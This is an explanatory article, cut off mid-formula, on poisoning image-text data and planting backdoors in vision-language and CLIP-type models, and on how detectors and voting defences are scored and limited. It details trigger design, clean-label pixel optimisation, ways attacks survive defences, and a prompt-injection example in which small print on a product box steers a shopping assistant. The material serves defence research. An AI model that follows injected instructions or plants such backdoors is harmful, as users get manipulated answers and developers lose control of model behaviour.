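# Poisoned text and images in multimodal AI, and the datasets used to test defences

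## Where poisoned text and images enter a model, and how defences are scored

Data poisoning means tampering with data that an AI model will learn from, retrieve or read, in order to change what the model does. Multimodal models handle pictures and text together, so an attacker can tamper with the image, the words beside it, or the pairing of the two. Developers gather most of the data from the open web, by the hundreds of millions of items, and people look at only a small fraction of it. Researchers therefore build detectors (programs that label an item as poisoned or clean) and test them on adversarial datasets (labelled collections of attacks and harmless items).

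### How the models work

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a piece of text, usually a question or an instruction, and produces text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on such models, describes the usual design as three parts in a row. An image encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers that summarise the picture. A projection module, often a very small network, converts those numbers into the form in which the language model represents words, so that pieces of the picture can stand in its input next to the words of the question. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an image $I$, an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$, the model computes

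$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I),$$

which means that each new token depends on the picture, the instruction and everything written so far.

Developers of VLMs often use a pretrained image encoder from CLIP or a related model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP at OpenAI on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map to the same numerical space. It was trained in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of $N$ pairs has $N \times N$ possible pairings of image and caption, of which only $N$ are real. Each training step adjusts both encoders to raise the cosine similarity (how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction) of the $N$ real pairs and lower it for the other $N^2 - N$. After training, a photograph of a dog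 lies close to the words "a photo of a dog" in the shared space. CLIP can therefore classify pictures with no further training, by encoding "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and comparing which lies nearer to the picture. Training does not check whether captions are true, so it moves an image towards a false caption in the same way as towards a true one.

### Four points of entry

Between the web and the finished answer, an outsider gets four chances to tamper with the data.

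The largest entry point is the web-scraped training corpus. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could get altered items into one. Image-caption datasets such as LAION-400M are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, and each team downloads the images itself, perhaps years after the list was compiled. If a domain has lapsed by then, whoever buys it can choose which images its addresses return. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, and that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. The buyer cannot change the captions, which are in the published list. An attacker can poison text through Wikipedia, whose snapshots capture articles in a predictable order. A vandal can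 edit a page minutes before its capture, and the edit stays in the snapshot after moderators have reverted it on the site. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted a check that compares each download with a cryptographic fingerprint of the original, although this also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing. In 2023 the researchers knew of no real case of anyone poisoning a web-scale dataset.

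Developers later train a VLM to follow instructions, using a smaller fine-tuning set of triplets that each contain an image, an instruction and a good response. *ProjLens* (2026), a study of how backdoors work inside these models, notes that providers often get this data by crawling the web or paying outside labellers, and either source can introduce altered triplets. An attack needs only a few of them. In a set of 20,000 examples, the size that *BackdoorVLM* used, one per cent is about 200.

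Attackers can also poison the knowledge base from which a system retrieves documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program called the retriever searches this knowledge base for items relevant to the user's question, and the model uses them to answer. In *Vis-Poison*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked such systems by adding one edited picture per question, without control over any text or access to the system's internals. For example, an edit to a rooster's foot may not change an automatic caption about a rooster in a yard, but it can determine the answer to a question about how many toes roosters have.

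The last entry point is the live input, which is the web page, screenshot or photograph that the model reads for the task at hand. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes attackers who hide instructions in an image, which the model then follows as if its user had typed them. This is called prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. So a shopping assistant that reads a product photo may follow small print on the box telling it to recommend the product.

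Training-time poisoning enters through the training corpus or the fine-tuning set. It changes the model's parameters, so deleting the bad pairs afterwards doesn't remove the learned behaviour. Use-time poisoning enters through the retrieval store or the live input. It doesn't change the parameters, and it ends when someone removes the poisoned item. NIST makes nearly the same distinction but uses the word "poisoning" only for the training stage. Researchers who attack retrieval stores use it more broadly, and the broader sense makes defences easier to compare.

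Defenders usually have more time and data before training than during use. A filter, which removes suspect examples before training, can compare each pair with a million others, even if this takes days. A detector that works during use often has only one item to examine and must decide while a user waits. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on backdoor defences, calls a defence "offline" if it has no time limit and "online" if it must work while the model runs.

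### One photograph, poisoned several ways

Suppose the corpus contains a photo of a dog captioned "a dog on the lawn", and an attacker wants a CLIP-type model to classify the photo as a basketball. The target comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021), the first study of such attacks on such models.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to associate one particular image, such as a snapshot of a dog, with the wrong concept, such as basketball. He adds copies of the snapshot to the training corpus, each with a different caption about basketball. If every copy had the same caption, training could match the pair by moving the caption's embedding towards the dog's, which wouldn't help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis chose diverse captions because it is then simpler for training to move the one image than all the captions. After training,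 the snapshot's embedding is among those of basketball images, while the embeddings of other dog photographs stay where they were.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. To plant one, an attacker might add the same small checkerboard to the corner of many unrelated photographs (dogs, kitchens, street scenes) and give them all basketball captions. Because the pictures share only the checkerboard, the model learns to associate it with the word "basketball". The model then still recognises a dog in an ordinary photograph, but identifies the same photograph as a basketball when the checkerboard is added. A trigger can also be a phrase in the text, or a visual pattern and a phrase together. NIST observes that a backdoor requires more of the attacker than targeted poisoning does, because someone has to add the trigger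 to the input when the model is in use.

Both of these are dirty-label attacks, in which the caption contradicts the picture and a person who glanced at the pair would notice. In a clean-label attack, the caption fits the picture, so there is no contradiction to notice. *CleanCLIP* (2023) tested a version called "label-consistent", in which the attacker adds the trigger to a picture and leaves its caption unchanged. In the basketball case, the attacker would leave the dog out of the corpus, add the checkerboard to photographs that really do show basketballs, and keep the true captions. The model can still learn to associate checkerboards with basketballs, and the attacker adds the checkerboard to the dog's picture only when the model is in use. Subtler attacks replace the visible pattern with changes too faint to see.

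NIST defines clean-label poisoning as poisoning in which the attacker controls everything except the label. Someone who buys a lapsed domain fits that definition, because they can change the images it serves but not the captions. However, the buyer can find an image address whose caption already mentions basketball and serve a photo of a dog from it, which makes the pair as visibly mismatched as a dirty-label one. For detectors that compare images with captions, it is more useful to call a pair "clean-label" when the image and caption appear to match to a human.

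The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of examples, and it can be very small. Carlini and Terzis put three poisoned pairs into a dataset of 3 million, a rate of 0.0001%, and the trained model gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in 40% of trials. Their backdoor needed a higher rate, and worked about half the time at 0.01%, or 300 pairs. $60 would have bought the same share of LAION-400M, but this doesn't show that a backdoor would have cost $60, because Carlini and Terzis let their attacker write the captions too.

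### Measuring the attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, this means the share of inputs containing the trigger that set it off. Researchers also measure accuracy on clean inputs to check whether the poisoned model still works normally. An attacker wants both to be high, since a model that fails at everything soon gets replaced. One test in *BackdoorVLM* used a text trigger meant to make LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, refuse to answer. With about 1% of the fine-tuning set poisoned, the model refused every time the trigger was present and never without it, while its score on ordinary questions about pictures fell from 76.7 to 75.2, a drop no user would notice.

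An ASR needs a baseline, because an unpoisoned model may already do what the attacker wants. When the aim was to get harmful requests answered, the unpoisoned LLaVA complied in 35.6% of the same benchmark's tests without a trigger. An ASR also depends on what counts as an attempt. Liang and colleagues report three rates for their retrieval attack: how often the retriever returns the poisoned picture, how often the model gives the attacker's answer once it has that picture, and how often both happen. The combined rate ran from 40% to 65% with knowledge bases of 30,000 entries. With captions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the retrieval rate fell from 92.8% of questions when the knowledge base held 1,000 ordinary photographs to 79.8% when it held 30,000. All three rates cover only the 4,416 of 6,046 edited pictures that passed an automatic check, on the reasoning that an attacker can discard failures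 in private. The rates fairly describe an attacker's odds with a picture that has passed the check, but not the success rate of the whole method, which includes making the picture.

### Measuring the detector

Recall and the false positive rate (FPR) describe a detector's performance. Recall is the share of poisoned items it catches, and FPR is the share of clean items it wrongly flags. Each is calculated from only one of the two groups, so neither reflects the groups' sizes, which are very unequal in poisoned data.

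Take a corpus of 1,000,000 image-caption pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, and a filter with 98% recall and a 5% FPR. The filter catches 980 of the 1,000 poisons. It also discards 5% of the 999,000 clean pairs, which is 49,950. Of the 50,930 pairs that it removes, 980 are poison, or 1.9%. In general, with poison rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the poisoned share of what the filter removes is

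$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The same filter looks very different as the poison rate changes:

| Poisoned pairs per million | Poison caught | Clean pairs discarded | Poison as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 45,000 | 68.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 49,500 | 16.5% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 100 | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

These are realistic numbers for a good filter. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *TraceGuard* an average recall of 98.4% and an FPR of 5.4% over 19 attack set-ups. Their method requires no advance knowledge of the attack or the poison rate.

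Whether losing 49,950 harmless pairs matters depends on the task. A developer with a web-scale corpus can probably spare one pair in twenty if the losses are spread evenly, but they may not be. Li and colleagues note that rare but harmless examples can also get extreme scores on the measurements their filter uses, and a corpus has few of these to lose. Anyone inspecting the flagged pairs by hand would check about fifty harmless pairs for every poisoned one. If a use-time detector blocked one harmless picture in twenty, people would get annoyed and switch it off.

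The 20 poisons that get through deserve as much attention as the false alarms. They make up about 0.002% of the filtered corpus. That is below the 0.01% at which Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked half the time, but about twenty times the rate at which their targeted poisoning worked in 40% of trials. If all 20 were copies of the dog snapshot, a filter with 98% recall might not have stopped the attack. Careful testers therefore also train a model on the filtered data and attack it. Li and colleagues did so, and the attack's remaining effect was at most 1% in 13 of their 19 set-ups and higher in the other six.

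All these scores depend on the test builders' choices about how rare the poison is, where it enters, whether captions match their pictures, which harmless items accompany the attacks, and whether the attacker knows the defence. Any published score therefore leaves open what a realistic test would contain and whether a good result carries over to attacks that were not tested. Li and colleagues give some reason to doubt their own method, which missed poison that attackers designed with the filter in mind and discarded data from corpora that contained no poison. Recall of 98% could mean that a detector has found a feature that poisoning cannot work without, or only that it fits the particular attacks and source datasets in the test.

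## What theory says a detector can and cannot see

A detector can separate poisoned items from clean ones only as far as the two differ in the data it reads. The total variation distance measures that difference and sets a ceiling on recall for every possible detector.

### Judging one item at a time

Let $P_0$ be the distribution of clean items and $P_1$ the distribution of poisoned items. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) gives the standard definition of the distance between them:

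$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0) = \sup_A |P_1(A) - P_0(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all sets of possible items. In words, it is the largest gap in probability that any yes-or-no question about an item can produce. If 30% of poisoned captions and 2% of clean ones mention basketball, the distance is at least 0.28. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap.

A detector is also a yes-or-no question about an item. If $A$ is the set of items that it flags, then $P_1(A)$ is its recall $r$ and $P_0(A)$ is its false positive rate $f$, so

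$$r - f \le \mathrm{TV}(P_1, P_0).$$

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of how AI agents monitor themselves, derives the bound this way. At a distance of 0.10 and a false positive rate of 5%, recall cannot exceed 15%, so a filter would catch at most 150 of 1,000 poisons in a corpus.

Even the best detector can fall short of that ceiling. Suppose a suspicion score is low, medium or high for 70%, 20% and 10% of clean items, and for 60%, 20% and 20% of poisoned ones. The TV distance is then 0.10. A detector that flags every item with a high score has a recall of 20% and an FPR of 10%, so the gap between them equals the TV distance. To lower the FPR to 5%, it can flag only half of the high-scoring items, and recall drops to 10%, below the ceiling of 15%. In general, the share of poisoned items missed plus the share of clean items flagged is at least $1 - \mathrm{TV}$, a bound that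 *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) takes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The distance between clean and poisoned data depends on what the detector measures. In a label-consistent attack the captions are true, so a score for how well each caption fits its picture hardly differs between clean and poisoned pairs, even though every poisoned picture contains the same checkerboard. Li and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity score, at a 5% false positive rate, caught at most 13% of the poison in any of five attacks. No detector that uses only this score can exceed the ceiling set by that distance, but one that uses other information may have a higher ceiling.

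### Judging many items together

A detector that judges items in groups can do better, because the distance between a poisoned group and a clean one can grow with group size. For independent items, *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (2025) notes that the distance between groups is at most the sum of the distances between items. For five items at 0.10 each, this bound is 0.50. For ten it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so it no longer rules anything out. The distance often grows more slowly than the bound allows. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper about detecting AI-written text, cites a result that reliable detection takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ independent samples at distance $\delta$, or roughly 100 at 0.10.

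With the three-level score, poisoned items are easier to detect in groups than one at a time. A group of 100 clean items has 10 high scores on average, and a group of 100 poisoned items has 20. A rule that flags any group with at least 16 high scores catches 87% of the poisoned groups and wrongly flags 4% of the clean ones. Judging single items by the same score, at a false positive rate of 5%, catches 10% of the poisoned items.

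Items from one attacker are rarely independent, which can further help the defender. If an attacker picks an ordinary pair at random and inserts it fifty times, each copy alone looks exactly like a clean pair, so the distance for single items is zero. But a program that compares items with one another would easily detect the fifty identical pairs.

The defender does not know in advance how to group the items, and pooling scores across the whole corpus does not reveal the poison. With 1,000 poisons in a million pairs, the poison adds about 100 high scores to a total of about 100,000, and chance alone moves that total by about 300 in either direction. The defender therefore has to guess what the poisoned items have in common before grouping them.

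### What poison has to do to a model

Li and colleagues base their guess on what poison must accomplish during training. Let $J$ measure how strongly a trained model shows the behaviour that the attacker wants. Write $J_0$ for its value after training on the clean examples alone, and $J_1$ for its value after training on the clean and poisoned examples together. The attack succeeds if the poison raises $J$ by at least some threshold $\kappa$:

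$$\Delta J = J_1 - J_0 \ge \kappa.$$

This is a definition and involves no approximation. The next step divides the increase among the patterns that poisoned examples share. A pattern $z$ might be a checkerboard, a phrase, or a looser association between dogs and talk of basketball. If $\epsilon$ is the poison rate and $I(z)$ the contribution of pattern $z$, then

$$\Delta J = R + \epsilon \sum_{z} I(z).$$

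The contributions $I(z)$ are first-order approximations. They treat each example's effect as small and separate, and add the effects up. The remainder $R$ holds whatever this leaves out, such as interactions between examples. Li and colleagues assume that $R$ is smaller in size than $\kappa$, so that it could not make the attack succeed by itself. The patterns must then supply the rest, and with $|\mathcal{Z}|$ patterns at least one of them must supply an average share:

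$$\max_z I(z) \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal{Z}|}.$$

If $R$ stays the same, halving the poison rate doubles the minimum influence that the strongest pattern must have. An attacker who uses four patterns instead of one cuts that minimum to a quarter.

A further first-order approximation, of the effect of one small training step, splits a pattern's influence into two parts:

$$I(z) = -p_z \langle \nabla J, \bar{g}_z \rangle.$$

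Here $p_z$ is the share of poisoned examples that carry the pattern, $\bar{g}_z$ is the average of those examples' gradients, and $\nabla J$ is the direction of parameter change that raises $J$ fastest. An example's gradient is the list of numbers that training uses to adjust the model's parameters for that example. Gradients that point the same way reinforce one another, and others partly cancel. The average of a hundred equally large gradients is as large as each one if they all point the same way, but only a tenth as large if they are at right angles to one another. A small poison set therefore needs a recurring pattern in examples that push the model the same way.

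For a linear layer that handles one list of numbers per example, the agreement between two gradients is exactly the product of two similarities:

$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle = \langle h_i, h_j \rangle \, \langle \delta_i, \delta_j \rangle,$$

where $h$ is what enters the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. Poisons with a common target should have similar $\delta$. That leaves the similarity of the $h$, which a defender can try to estimate with public encoders, without training the model. For this reason TraceGuard, the filter that Li and colleagues built, looks for recurring phrases and for pairs whose image and caption have different neighbours.

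The argument does not guarantee a visible trace. It assumes a limit on $R$, but the interactions could be large in a model trained for many steps. A pattern with stronger gradients also needs fewer repetitions. Carlini and Terzis's targeted attack needed only three poisoned pairs, and three repetitions of a phrase do not stand out in a web corpus. Poisoned examples may share a meaning but no words or pixels. Public encoders may also represent examples differently from the model under attack. Finally, the argument sets a minimum for poison but no maximum for clean data. Clean data has repeated patterns of its own, so the total variation distance between the two may be small. Li and colleagues therefore present the separation as a prediction to test.

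Even a defender who knows what a trigger does can mistake an ordinary feature of clean data for one. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in an image classifier's training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the model towards answering "cat". Nothing in the training photographs shows that the hats are an attack, since some cats do wear hats. They also found that a tennis ball acts as a trigger in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that nobody had tampered with. They conclude that every detector must assume something about the clean data or the attack.

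Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set contains one more such example. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. Like the influence argument, this assumption ties detection to the success of the attack. However, a clean dataset also has a strongest feature. Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, because a single extra photograph quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed.

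### Outvoting poison without finding it

A developer can also limit the damage without detecting anything. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate sub-model on each, and lets the sub-models vote on every input. A fixed calculation on each training item alone decides which part it goes to. A poisoned item an attacker inserts therefore reaches only one sub-model and can flip at most one vote, whatever it contains.

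Suppose 300 sub-models label a photograph "dog" and 180 label it "basketball". Each poisoned item can move at most one vote from "dog" to "basketball", which narrows the lead of 120 by two. Sixty poisoned items can therefore produce a tie at 240 votes each, so the answer stays "dog" with up to 60 of them if the tie-breaking rule favours "dog", and up to 59 if it doesn't. Altering an item counts as a deletion plus an insertion, which can affect two parts of the training data and so two votes. With the same lead, the answer is therefore safe against only about 30 altered items.

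The guarantee, called a certificate, also applies when the training data may already contain poison. If "dog" leads by 120 when a developer counts the sub-models' votes, and the attacker inserted no more than 59 items, training on only the clean data would have produced the same answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this protection extends to backdoors if the trigger wouldn't work on a model trained on clean data.

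Splitting the data lowers accuracy, because each sub-model learns from only a fragment of it. Levine and Feizi measured accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which the vote is still correct and certified for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Sub-models | Training images for each | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
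|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 55.9% | 4 |

Adding sub-models increases protection on digits, because twenty examples are nearly enough to train each one. On photographs, the extra sub-models are so weak that their votes scatter and the winning class's lead shrinks, so the developer loses both accuracy and protection. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many features that matter for accuracy appear in only a few examples. If the corpus has 40 photographs of a dog breed, most of 1,000 sub-models are trained without any of them.

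A better method may not avoid this drawback. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least $n$ clean examples to learn, no method can withstand more than about $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. If so, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as its sub-models learn from as few examples as possible.

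A certificate from $k$ sub-models can never exceed $k/2$ insertions, its value when the vote is unanimous, and this limit is restrictive at web scale. Certifying a model against 40,000 insertions, the number of LAION-400M images that Carlini and colleagues estimated an attacker could poison for $60, would take at least 80,000 sub-models. Each would train on about 5,000 pairs, less than a sixth of a CLIP training batch. Against an attack with three poisoned pairs, seven sub-models that all agree would be enough. Voting is therefore most practical against the tiny attacks that a filter is most likely to miss. However, it needs answers that can be counted, such as class labels, and a VLM writes free text.

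### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Filtering and voting both require the developer to control training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where a customer pays someone else to train a classifier. It proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can find.

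One construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, the technique by which software verifies who sent a message. The altered classifier contains a checking routine that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine returns the answer the trainer wants. Only someone with the secret key can produce valid signatures. A customer who submits inputs and looks at the answers can't find, in a feasible time, an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who examined the network's parameters might still notice the checking routine.

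Their other construction withstands even that examination, but they proved this only for simple networks with one hidden layer. In the main version, the training program draws this layer's weights at random and never adjusts them. The dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that conceals a secret direction, and adding the secret key to an input then flips the answer. Even for a customer who can inspect every weight and all the training data, telling these weights from honest ones is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, on which cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The weights do differ statistically, so the obstacle is computing time, whereas the total variation limit holds even for detectors with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, because in practice training usually adjusts all the weights.

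The training data in this construction is clean, so a perfect filter would find nothing to remove. The attacker must control the random numbers or, for the signature backdoor, the finished model. Someone who only places pictures and captions on the web controls neither, so the theorems don't cover them. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through data would probably fail their standard of undetectability, because statistical defences have found traces of such attacks, but they did not prove this.

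Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related result for attackers who act only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples produces a model that responds to the right triggers, then the trigger rule can be learned from them. A defender with full access to the model and equally many examples, each marked as triggering or not, can learn the rule in the same way. It also follows that an attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on four text-only language models, with 10,000 triggers hidden in lists of 16 numbers. The backdoor and the defender's reconstruction were both 85% to 94% accurate when the rule depended on one secret position in the list, but both stayed at about 50%, the level of chance, when it depended on secret weights for all 16 positions.

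A developer filtering a new corpus has no such marked examples, and Kaneko's proof concerns recovering a trigger rule, not spotting poisoned pairs. The proof also excludes attackers who leave the labels unchanged and craft the images to fit a secret key. Neither his proof nor those of Goldwasser and colleagues shows what such an attacker could hide, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic hardness this way.

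## Experiments on making poisoned images

The simplest poisoned image is an ordinary photograph with a false caption. Researchers later used optimisation to design triggers, and then to alter the photographs so that the captions could stay true. For the subtler attacks, they also assume that the attacker knows more about the model.

### False captions and visible patches

In Carlini and Terzis's experiments on CLIP-type models, the attacker chose the images and captions but had no access to the model and no influence over its training or later use. The researchers searched the corpus for captions containing the target word, such as "basketball". Some described something else, such as a hoop on the side of a house, but enough fitted the target for the attack to work.

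The 40% success rate with three poisoned pairs in 3 million is far above chance, because the model had to put the chosen picture in the attacker's target class out of 1,000 classes. At the same poison rate, with 15 pairs in a corpus of 15 million, the attack succeeded in 20% of trials.

The backdoor used a checkerboard patch of 16 × 16 pixels on images of 224 × 224, about half a per cent of the picture, and worked half the time with 300 poisoned pairs. Measuring success at just three poison rates took about 10,000 GPU hours, because every backdoor requires a newly trained model. For further experiments, Carlini and Terzis used a measure that needed less computation: how similar the encodings of two unrelated photographs become when both carry the patch. Ordinary pairs had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. In a model trained with 0.01% poison, patched pairs had a similarity of 0.78.

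By this measure, the number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the corpus. Three hundred poisoned pairs had almost the same effect among 50,000 examples as among 3 million, although the poison rate was 60 times higher in the smaller corpus. With 75 pairs, the effect weakened only when the corpus grew beyond a million examples. A test on a small corpus may therefore greatly overstate the poison rate an attack needs at web scale.

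The backdoor started working with a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, but not with one of 2 × 2. With fewer than about 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked better if the patch was always in the same corner. With more pairs, it was much stronger if the patches were in random places, and the trigger then worked anywhere in a picture. Larger models were easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, but it worked every time in one with 30 million.

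### Blended and optimised triggers

A checkerboard is easy to see. A blended trigger is fainter, because the attacker spreads it over the whole picture. If $x$ is the photograph and $t$ the pattern, the poisoned image is

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha t,$$

where a small $\alpha$ keeps the pattern weak. The caption is usually still false. In the set-up that *CleanCLIP* used for most of its attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to 1,500 of 3 million training images and replaces their captions with ones for the target class.

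Testing a defence only against random-noise triggers can make it look more effective than it is. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) compared these triggers with structured ones, such as stripes, and found that both planted backdoors equally well. CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes a poisoned model on clean data, removed most of the effect of the random noise, but the structured triggers usually kept a very high success rate. After the fine-tuning, pictures with a structured trigger still formed a separate cluster in the model's encodings.

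An attacker can also optimise the trigger pattern, as Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did in *BadCLIP*. They moved the encodings of triggered pictures close to that of the target's text, for example "a photo of a banana", so that learning the backdoor changes the model's parameters only slightly and is harder to detect. They also moved these encodings close to those of real pictures of the target, so that fine-tuning on clean pictures of bananas tends to preserve the association the defender wants to erase. The attacker needs a pretrained CLIP model to optimise the trigger, which Carlini and Terzis's attacker did not. *CleanerCLIP* (2024), which proposes a different defence, describes BadCLIP as an attack that existing fine-tuning defences fail to stop.

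*BadCLIP++* (2026) uses a small trigger that resembles a QR code and chooses which training images to poison by how well they suit the target. It reports near-perfect success across five model architectures and nineteen defences, with no change in accuracy on clean images. The poison rate was 0.3%, thirty times the rate at which the plain checkerboard worked half the time. So the extra effort went into surviving defences, and these results do not show that an optimised trigger needs less poison.

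Bai et al. (2024), in a different paper called *BadCLIP*, report success above 99% in most cases on 11 datasets. Their trigger is a layer of optimised noise. The attacker also trains the learned prompts that adapt CLIP to a new task, and Bai et al. assume that the attacker fully knows the model's architecture and parameters. The result therefore applies to someone who supplies a finished model, not to an outsider who places pictures on the web.

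### Poison with a true caption

Suppose an attacker wants a VLM to identify photographs of Donald Trump as Joe Biden. If the attacker puts Biden's name under pictures of Trump, any reviewer will notice. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, started instead from photographs of Biden with captions that name him correctly. They altered the pixels so that an image encoder would place these photographs near photographs of Trump:

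$$\min_{x_p} \; \|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

Here $x_d$ is a clean photograph of the destination concept, Biden, and $x_o$ is one of the original concept, Trump. The attacker publishes the poisoned photograph, $x_p$. $F$ is the image encoder, so the first expression is the distance between the encodings of the poisoned photograph and the photograph of Trump. The second expression is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change.

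Xu and colleagues set the limit $\epsilon$ to 8/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each number can change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. The limit applies to each number separately, so all 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 pixel image can change at once. The optimiser chooses the changes so that their small effects on the encoding add up. At each step, it works out which change to each number would bring the two encodings closer, adjusts the numbers slightly in that direction, and reduces any change that exceeds the limit. This took 2,000 steps and an average of 86 seconds per image on one GPU.

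During fine-tuning, the language model receives an encoding similar to that of a photograph of Trump, paired with text about Biden, and learns to associate the two. When a user later submits an ordinary photograph of Trump and asks who it shows, the model outputs "Joe Biden". The attack needs no trigger, so the attacker does not need to do anything after training.

The texts have to match the pictures and stress the destination concept, so a VLM described each picture and a language model then rewrote the description. This rewriting mattered most for what Xu and colleagues call persuasion attacks, in which the destination is a claim instead of a name. To make a model describe junk food as healthy, they needed texts about nutritious meals that emphasize vitamins and protein, which a plain description of a salad may not mention.

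The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 pairs of images and descriptions, to which they added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs. With 30 poisoned pairs, the model mistook Trump for Biden in more than 60% of new photographs, and a check-engine light for a low-fuel light in more than 60% as well. With 50 or more (50 is a poison rate of about 1.4%), the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time for the politicians and more than 80% for the dashboard lights. Scores on two standard tests of visual question answering hardly changed. MiniGPT-v2, another open vision-language model, was somewhat harder to poison, with a success rate above 50% at 50 poisoned pairs.

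The persuasion results are harder to interpret. One task was to make the model output that video games are good for children's physical health, but the unpoisoned LLaVA already gave this answer for about half of the test photographs, so only success above that rate can be due to the poison. The automatic judge of these answers agreed with human raters in 99% of cases.

Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add image-text pairs to the training data but cannot otherwise influence training. In the main experiments the attacker also knows the image encoder, which is plausible for open VLMs because their public encoders often stay unchanged during fine-tuning. The small fine-tuning set is a greater reason for caution about the results, and the attack failed in the later tests of *BackdoorVLM*. The poison may also be easier to detect than its accurate captions suggest. A person would see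 a picture that matches its caption about Biden, but the encoder places the picture near images of Trump, so a program that compared the picture and caption using the same encoder could in principle detect a mismatch.

### Poisoned preference pairs

After fine-tuning, developers often train a VLM on preference pairs, each with an image $I$, a question $x$, a better answer $y^+$ and a worse answer $y^-$. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

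$$-\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid I, x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid I, x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training makes the better answer more likely, relative to the worse one, than it was at the start.

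Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, poisoned this stage by changing only the images' pixels, again by at most 8/255. They left the answers and the labels that mark the better answer unchanged. A poisoned example might show Biden, with a better answer that names Biden and a worse one that names Trump, so the label is still correct.

Their optimiser works on gradients, where Shadowcast's works on encodings. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer on photographs of Trump, and $g_p$ the gradient of the DPO loss on the poisoned pairs. The optimiser adjusts the pixels to maximise

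$$\frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

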